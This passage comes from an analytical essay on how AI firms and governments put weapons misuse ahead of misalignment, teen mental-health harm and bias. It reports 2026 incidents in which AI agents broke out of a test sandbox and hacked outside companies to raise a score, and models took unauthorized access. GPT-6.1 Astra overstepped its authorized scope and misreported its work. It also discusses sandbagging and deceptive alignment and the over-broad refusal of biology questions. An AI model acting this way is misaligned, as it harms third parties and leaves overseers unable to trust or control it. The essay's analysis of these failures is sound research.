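| Cyberattacks | Tracked capability, rated Critical | Yes, and it restricts internal use too |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked capability | Yes |
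| Misaligned behavior | Alignment tests | No, but separate tests can block internal use |
| Self-harm and violence | Scores on difficult conversations | No |
| Harm to users under 18 | Scores in six categories, including eating disorders and emotional reliance | No |
| Mental health | Tests with simulated users | No |
| False statements | Tests on conversations that users flagged | No |

Bias has no heading of its own in the nine sections before the assessment of tracked capabilities. The image tests include a category for hateful content, but a model can avoid hateful language and still rank job applicants unfairly.

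The right-hand column does not mean that OpenAI would release a model regardless of its scores on self-harm. OpenAI trains its models on these subjects and tests whether their behavior "meets our safety bar", but it doesn't publish where that bar is in the sections on self-harm and on teenagers. It has also acted without a threshold. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering, and it later said that problems of personality and reliability could block a launch. Such decisions rest on the company's discretion, whereas outsiders can check a decision about biology against a published rule.

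Crossing a threshold has not usually stopped a release. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in both other tracked categories, according to system card passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI released it anyway, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. In practice, the thresholds let safety staff insist on conditions for release, and harms outside the tracked categories lack even that check. Anthropic similarly separates the public version of its September model from the restricted one with extra safeguards in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

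### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion had been one of the four risks in OpenAI's first framework, so the company could not have released a model rated High for it without safeguards that lowered the risk. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o, its main model, borderline medium on persuasion and low on the other three risks.

OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025. The announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, gives five criteria for tracking a capability: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A biological attack that a model made possible would meet all five. The effect of a chatbot that slowly shifts the opinions of millions of people would be harder to fit to the last criterion, and few researchers agree on how to measure it. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules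 for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning, and its investigations of influence operations.

This is a subtler kind of crowding out, in which weapons set the pattern for a serious risk and other harms did not fit it. But this does not explain why OpenAI also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its main list in the same revision, since a nuclear explosion is clearly instantaneous and severe. The company was narrowing its list in general. A persuasion threshold might also have restricted a product that sells partly on its conversational ability, although there is no evidence that this influenced the decision.

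### Harm to users and children

Psychological harm is the hardest case for defenders of the 2023 priorities. Families have sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented personalities, over bots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them. No publicly known attack has yet used a biological weapon that a chatbot helped to make.

OpenAI published its tests of GPT-4's help with weapons in March 2023. It named emotional reliance on its models as a subject for further study in August 2024, but did not announce new test sets for emotional reliance and mental health until October 2025, 31 months after the weapons results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update to ChatGPT, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI measured this itself, but a drop of that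 size suggests that the earlier neglect had left a lot of room for improvement.

The work has since expanded. GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor in all six of OpenAI's categories for users under 18, and OpenAI's October 2026 card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, includes a further mental health benchmark. Outside tests of the finished product were much less favorable. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" that October. The institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, had tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The model refused explicit sexual roleplay, but when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating from more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, no parent account received an alert.

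OpenAI's scores and the institute's rating can both be right, because a model may answer well while the alert system around it fails. Even so, OpenAI's handling of teenagers' safety compares poorly with its handling of biology. SecureBio reported the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals to OpenAI on 30 October and received an updated version on 6 November, 11 days before the release. The institute published its findings on teenagers seven weeks after OpenAI had announced the product, and could only ask the company to stop marketing it.

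Companies might have paid attention to psychological harm sooner if governments had not put weapons first. When officials name a risk, companies hire people to test for it, and none of the five risks in the July 2023 commitments was psychological. If dependence on chatbots had been on that list, OpenAI would probably have written a test for it before 2025.

Hardly anyone was asking for this harm to be on the list, which weakens the argument. Harris did not mention it in London, and it did not appear in the passages of the civil society letter that the organizers publicized. Strauss and colleagues found no company or university papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Listing a harm did not guarantee continued research either, since bias was one of the five risks in 2023 and company research on it still declined.

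The delay also has more ordinary causes. Dependence develops over months of use, so tests before release seldom reveal it. The companies own the conversations that would show it, and they earn money when people keep talking. The harm doesn't fit neatly into either of the two categories that safety teams use, misuse and misalignment. A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot all night isn't misusing it, and the model may be behaving as its designers intended. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November 2026 account of its safety measures, still describes the protections for released models in terms of these two categories.

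For these reasons, much earlier attention seems unlikely even without the CBRN priority, though it might have come some months sooner. Legislators, at least, dealt with both subjects. In October 2025, two weeks after California enacted its law on catastrophic risk, it enacted another requiring companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

The CBRN priority probably had its largest effect on the rules for releasing models. Anthropic's first policy covered only disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths, and OpenAI uses a similar scale. Deaths that happen one at a time, linked to separate conversations and with several contributing causes, are very unlikely to cross such a threshold even if there are many of them. The scale suits a biological attack, which was the companies' main concern when they adopted it.

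### The cost to biologists

The CBRN priority also made AI less useful to people working in biology, and here the cause is clear. Mowshowitz found in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions sent Fable 5's users to an older model. Anthropic had warned that the precautions were imperfect and could hinder the model when they should not, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

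Anthropic's blocks affected under 5% of sessions on average, across all sensitive topics, but they fell unevenly. A programmer might never see one, while a microbiologist could see several in a day. When the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% that August, it in effect conceded that most of them had inconvenienced users and prevented very little harm.

This was a calibration error more than a failure of the approach, and Anthropic corrected it within two months of the launch. Its biologist users were better placed than most of the other people in this section, because they were customers who could see exactly what they were losing, and they complained. People turned down for a loan by a biased model often don't know a model was involved.

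The remaining blocks affect virology and toxicology, whose specialists also develop vaccines and antidotes. Anthropic and OpenAI both have access programs for vetted researchers, but vetting is easiest for a large institute with a compliance office. It will probably be hardest for a student, an independent researcher or a laboratory in a poorer country, even when the work is the same.

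## Did the focus on misuse sideline misalignment?

Some developers of the leading models were already worried about misalignment in 2023. In July, the month of the White House commitments, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that they had no way to steer or control a potentially superintelligent AI. According to CSIS, they also doubted that the usual safety method, training on human feedback, would keep working once models became more capable than people. They hoped to find technical solutions by 2027.

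Governments nevertheless heard far more about weapons than about misalignment. One explanation is that officials understand a terrorist with a weapon more easily than a model with the wrong aims, so people who wanted governments to act raised misuse first.

### Why companies led with misuse

Anthropic came close to saying this when it published its biology tests that July. It called national security an area that governments are "naturally familiar with" and inferred that governments, companies and others could work on it together.

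The remark shows that Anthropic saw how well the subject suited governments, but it is weak evidence that the company chose biology for that reason. Anthropic's main stated reason was that it expected danger from biology to arrive sooner than risks such as deception, and Amodei had told the Senate much the same a day earlier. Timing and familiarity both favored biology, so it is hard to tell which mattered more to Anthropic.

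Familiarity probably mattered more to the officials listening. Michael Frank of CSIS thought the countries at Bletchley could easily agree on biological weapons, but he described "rogue AI" as a theoretical risk that people were still debating.

Some people who worried about misalignment disagreed with this order of priorities. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's 2025 policy, calls biological, chemical and cyber misuse "relatively low-stakes", at least for models that a company can withdraw, because small cases of misuse would probably happen and be noticed before a large one. This argument is reasonable for hacking, where small attacks are common, but weaker for biology, where the first successful misuse could start a pandemic. It doesn't apply to models that anyone can download.

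### What governments wrote and what they tested

Governments also covered misalignment in their 2023 documents. The White House commitments listed self-replication, Biden's order included evading human control among the abilities that make a model dangerous, and the UK made loss of control one of the Bletchley summit's two main subjects.

Governments were vaguer about loss of control than about weapons. In its paper on the summit's scope, the UK government illustrated misuse with biological attacks, cyberattacks and interference with critical systems. It gave no example of loss of control, which it described only as risks from advanced systems that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions". According to CSIS, delegates at the summit planned to list decisions that people should not hand over to an AI system.

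The gap in attention between misuse and misalignment was wider in what agencies did. Biden's order gave agencies a list of tasks on CBRN weapons but had no matching section on models that evade control, and the US AI Safety Institute's TRAINS taskforce did not cover such models either. The British institute was a partial exception, because its first published tests included models' ability to carry out tasks on their own.

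Similarly, by the end of 2024, Google, Amazon and Meta had reported on weapons but left gaps in their reporting on other risks, such as tool use or self-replication.

The agencies' focus on weapons more likely reflected their expertise than the level of danger from existing models. They employed weapons specialists who knew what a dangerous answer looked like, but no agency had staff with decades of experience of models that deceive people. Although the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control had found existing systems relatively easy to control, the UK had also rated the existing biological danger as limited, and governments built tests for that anyway.

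Strauss and colleagues found that company research had concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, so the weapons priority doesn't seem to have taken researchers away from misalignment. If the focus on weapons did sideline misalignment, it did so in government testing and in the rules that companies set for themselves.

### When misalignment entered company frameworks

Developers can set a threshold for autonomy, meaning what a model could do on its own, without assessing whether the model would try to do it. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 covered models that act and copy themselves without human control. OpenAI's first framework, three months later, had a category for model autonomy. OpenAI presented that framework as another way to meet its July 2023 commitments, in which self-replication was the item closest to loss of control.

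According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI's first framework had one sentence on misalignment, which called for "dependable evidence" that a model would not start tasks at the Critical level of risk unless told to. AI Lab Watch objected that OpenAI had not explained how it would get this evidence or how sure it needed to be.

OpenAI added safeguards against misalignment in April 2025. The clearest trigger was a High rating in hacking. OpenAI had to put the safeguards in place before using a model with that rating on a large scale internally. It explained that a model able to get around isolation and monitoring could weaken the company's defenses against every other risk. A High rating in biology did not by itself trigger these safeguards.

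The revised framework also named "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, and the undermining of safeguards. But OpenAI made these "Research Categories", which it studied without setting High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI said a risk could go there because the company could not yet measure it rigorously, or because the ability was dangerous mainly in weakening other safeguards. OpenAI's insistence on measurable risks had helped to remove persuasion from its main list, and it probably kept these two off the list as well.

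Google DeepMind announced its first framework on 17 May 2024 in Dragan, King and Dafoe's *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (2024). The framework's thresholds covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's summary of Google DeepMind (2024). The company later acknowledged in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that this version had "primarily focused on misuse risk".

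The February 2025 update added "deceptive alignment", the risk that a system deliberately undermines human control. Google DeepMind planned to detect when a model could reason well enough about means and ends to do this, then use automated monitoring to catch it. It did not expect monitoring to be enough for stronger models. Semafor, which described deceptive models as a theoretical problem, noted that the update came a week before the Paris summit. The summit was the deadline for the Seoul promises, but that may explain the update's date better than its content, because Google DeepMind already had a framework and the Seoul text did not ask for anything on deception.

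European rules are a more plausible influence on the next version, from September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) added scenarios in which a model interferes with its operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" its operations. This closely matches the definition of loss of control in the EU Code, which Google had signed and which came out two months earlier. The new version also added harmful manipulation, so the framework now covered all four risks the Code requires. Google DeepMind had written about deception before the Code was final, so the influence was not all one way.

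Even then, version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* called its misalignment thresholds "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and set no rule for how much risk was acceptable. The company added one in April 2026. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses the new threshold if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that the model will significantly undermine human control. The company must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from its own use of the model.

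| Company | Weapons risk enters its framework | Loss of control or misalignment enters | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | September 2023, as models that act and copy themselves | In the 2026 policy, limits on access, monitoring and evidence about deception |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | December 2023, as autonomy and one sentence on alignment | April 2025, mainly for models rated High in hacking |
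| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Autonomy in May 2024, deception in February 2025 | Exploratory from February 2025, with a rule on acceptable risk from April 2026 |

OpenAI adopted firm safeguards against misalignment 16 months after its first weapons thresholds, and Google DeepMind did so 23 months after its own. Anthropic fits this weapons-first pattern less well, because it gave autonomy and weapons equal standing from the start.

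### Whether weapons testing was a stepping stone

Anthropic answered the charge that it was working on the wrong problem by calling its biology work a "test project" for a method it wanted to repeat in other areas. Developers would decide which abilities future models should not have, measure those abilities, and build safeguards or alignment techniques against them. Anthropic expected this to help with deception too, and to teach developers about "warning shots", early incidents that reveal a danger before it causes a disaster. It also wanted impartial outside bodies to run tests for companies and governments.

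Some of the work on misuse has also helped with misalignment. Google DeepMind notes in its 2026 framework that security against people stealing a model's weights also protects against a model trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful hacking "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". Companies had developed the idea of a threshold with a required response mainly for weapons and hacking, and they applied it to misalignment too.

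The main objection is that a model's aims are harder to test than its knowledge. A tester can find out whether a model knows how a pathogen spreads by asking it. Asking a model about its aims doesn't reveal them, because a model with bad aims has reason to give the same reassuring answer as one with good aims. AI Lab Watch makes this point about OpenAI's plan to rely partly on tests of behavior, arguing that a model trying to subvert its safeguards could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none would show up before release.

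A simple calculation shows how little a clean result can prove. Suppose that a model does something seriously harmful in one task out of 100,000, at random. The chance that testers see no harmful action in 10,000 tasks is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

The model would therefore pass about nine times out of ten. If customers then gave it a million tasks, it would do harm in about ten of them. The testers could improve their odds by running more tests, unless the model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in them.

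This problem affects weapons testing too, because a model that sandbags could appear safe by giving wrong answers to questions about pathogens that it can answer correctly. For such a model, OpenAI planned to find a way to draw out its full ability or to assume a cautious upper limit. Testing for misuse therefore depends on some progress on misalignment, which is a reason to doubt that a company could safely finish work on one before starting on the other.

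The two risks also call for safeguards at different times. Rules against misuse mostly apply when outsiders get access, but a misaligned model can do damage while its developer is still building or using it. Under Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, if a model could help with weapons, the company has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough only before external release. If a model might undermine human control, the company also has to do this before high-risk internal uses.

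### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They did it to get a higher score on a hacking test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No malicious user was involved, and the agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set them, though by means it had tried to block.

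Companies had developed this kind of test largely to find out how much a model could help a criminal. Here it produced a warning about misalignment instead, which partly supports Anthropic's prediction of warning shots. The result doesn't answer the objection about measurement, because these agents did not successfully hide what they were doing, and a more careful model might have passed the test and waited to act.

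Other companies soon reported similar problems. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and said it planned an independent review with METR. A model that Meta was developing hacked an outside system, partly because an independent testing company had misconfigured the model's internet access. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

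In 2023, Anthropic expected the danger from biology to arrive well before dangers such as deception. In June 2026, it began to treat Mythos 5 as able to help people make known weapons, and within two months it and others reported that models had broken out of their tests. These incidents were mild compared with the disasters people feared, and breaking out of a test is not the same as deception. Still, misuse and misalignment became practical problems in the same summer, so the case for addressing misuse first, as the more urgent problem, looks weaker than it did in 2023.

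OpenAI responded on 18 August by announcing a two-week pause in some of its frontier training, including some for its next model, Astra, while it improved isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It also wrote that a misaligned model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm without any malicious user. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a signal that Astra was showing signs of misalignment, which goes somewhat further than Altman's words. Four days before the announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

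OpenAI released Astra in September. Later that month, it dropped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope that users had authorized and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

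Poor alignment results stopped the release altogether in this case, whereas reaching a weapons threshold had usually led OpenAI to release a model with extra safeguards. One reason may be that a classifier can help block malicious users, but it is much harder to build a safeguard for a model that misreports its own work. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be strict, since few customers want a coding agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. The decision was still at the company's discretion, because its framework sets no published threshold for such behavior.

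### Who brought misalignment back

Employees of the leading AI companies made the most visible demand. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, they published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day, including Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

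In 2023, companies had asked governments to test what a malicious person could do with a model, but the signatories of the 2026 letter asked for a way to slow down AI development itself, which classifiers could not provide. CNN linked the letter to the incident OpenAI had disclosed the week before. Collecting more than 1,000 signatures across rival companies probably took longer than a week, so the incident more likely strengthened the letter than inspired it. The incident did affect Altman, who said on a podcast soon afterwards that companies might have to pace AI development so that society could adapt.

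Officials in some places had continued to address misalignment. The EU Code made loss of control a required risk in July 2025, and California's law covered it two months later, both before the incidents. The British institute's testers also found some of the misbehavior. Washington was slower, and Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models used only hacking ability to decide which ones the government should review. By August, after the incidents, members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to a report that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu republished as *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

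The incidents probably did the most to change companies' behavior. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had added misalignment to their frameworks by April 2025, before any of these incidents and without an American rule requiring it, but OpenAI interrupted training only after its agents had hacked other companies. Company staff had contributed earlier by writing the safeguards and running the tests. American security officials seem to have contributed least, although they were already watching the models involved because of their interest in hacking.

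The argument about familiarity also holds in a modified form. Misalignment got Washington's attention when it looked like a computer break-in, a crime that governments have laws and agencies to deal with. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to report its own actions accurately was closer to the deception that Anthropic had postponed dealing with in 2023, and OpenAI caught it in internal testing.
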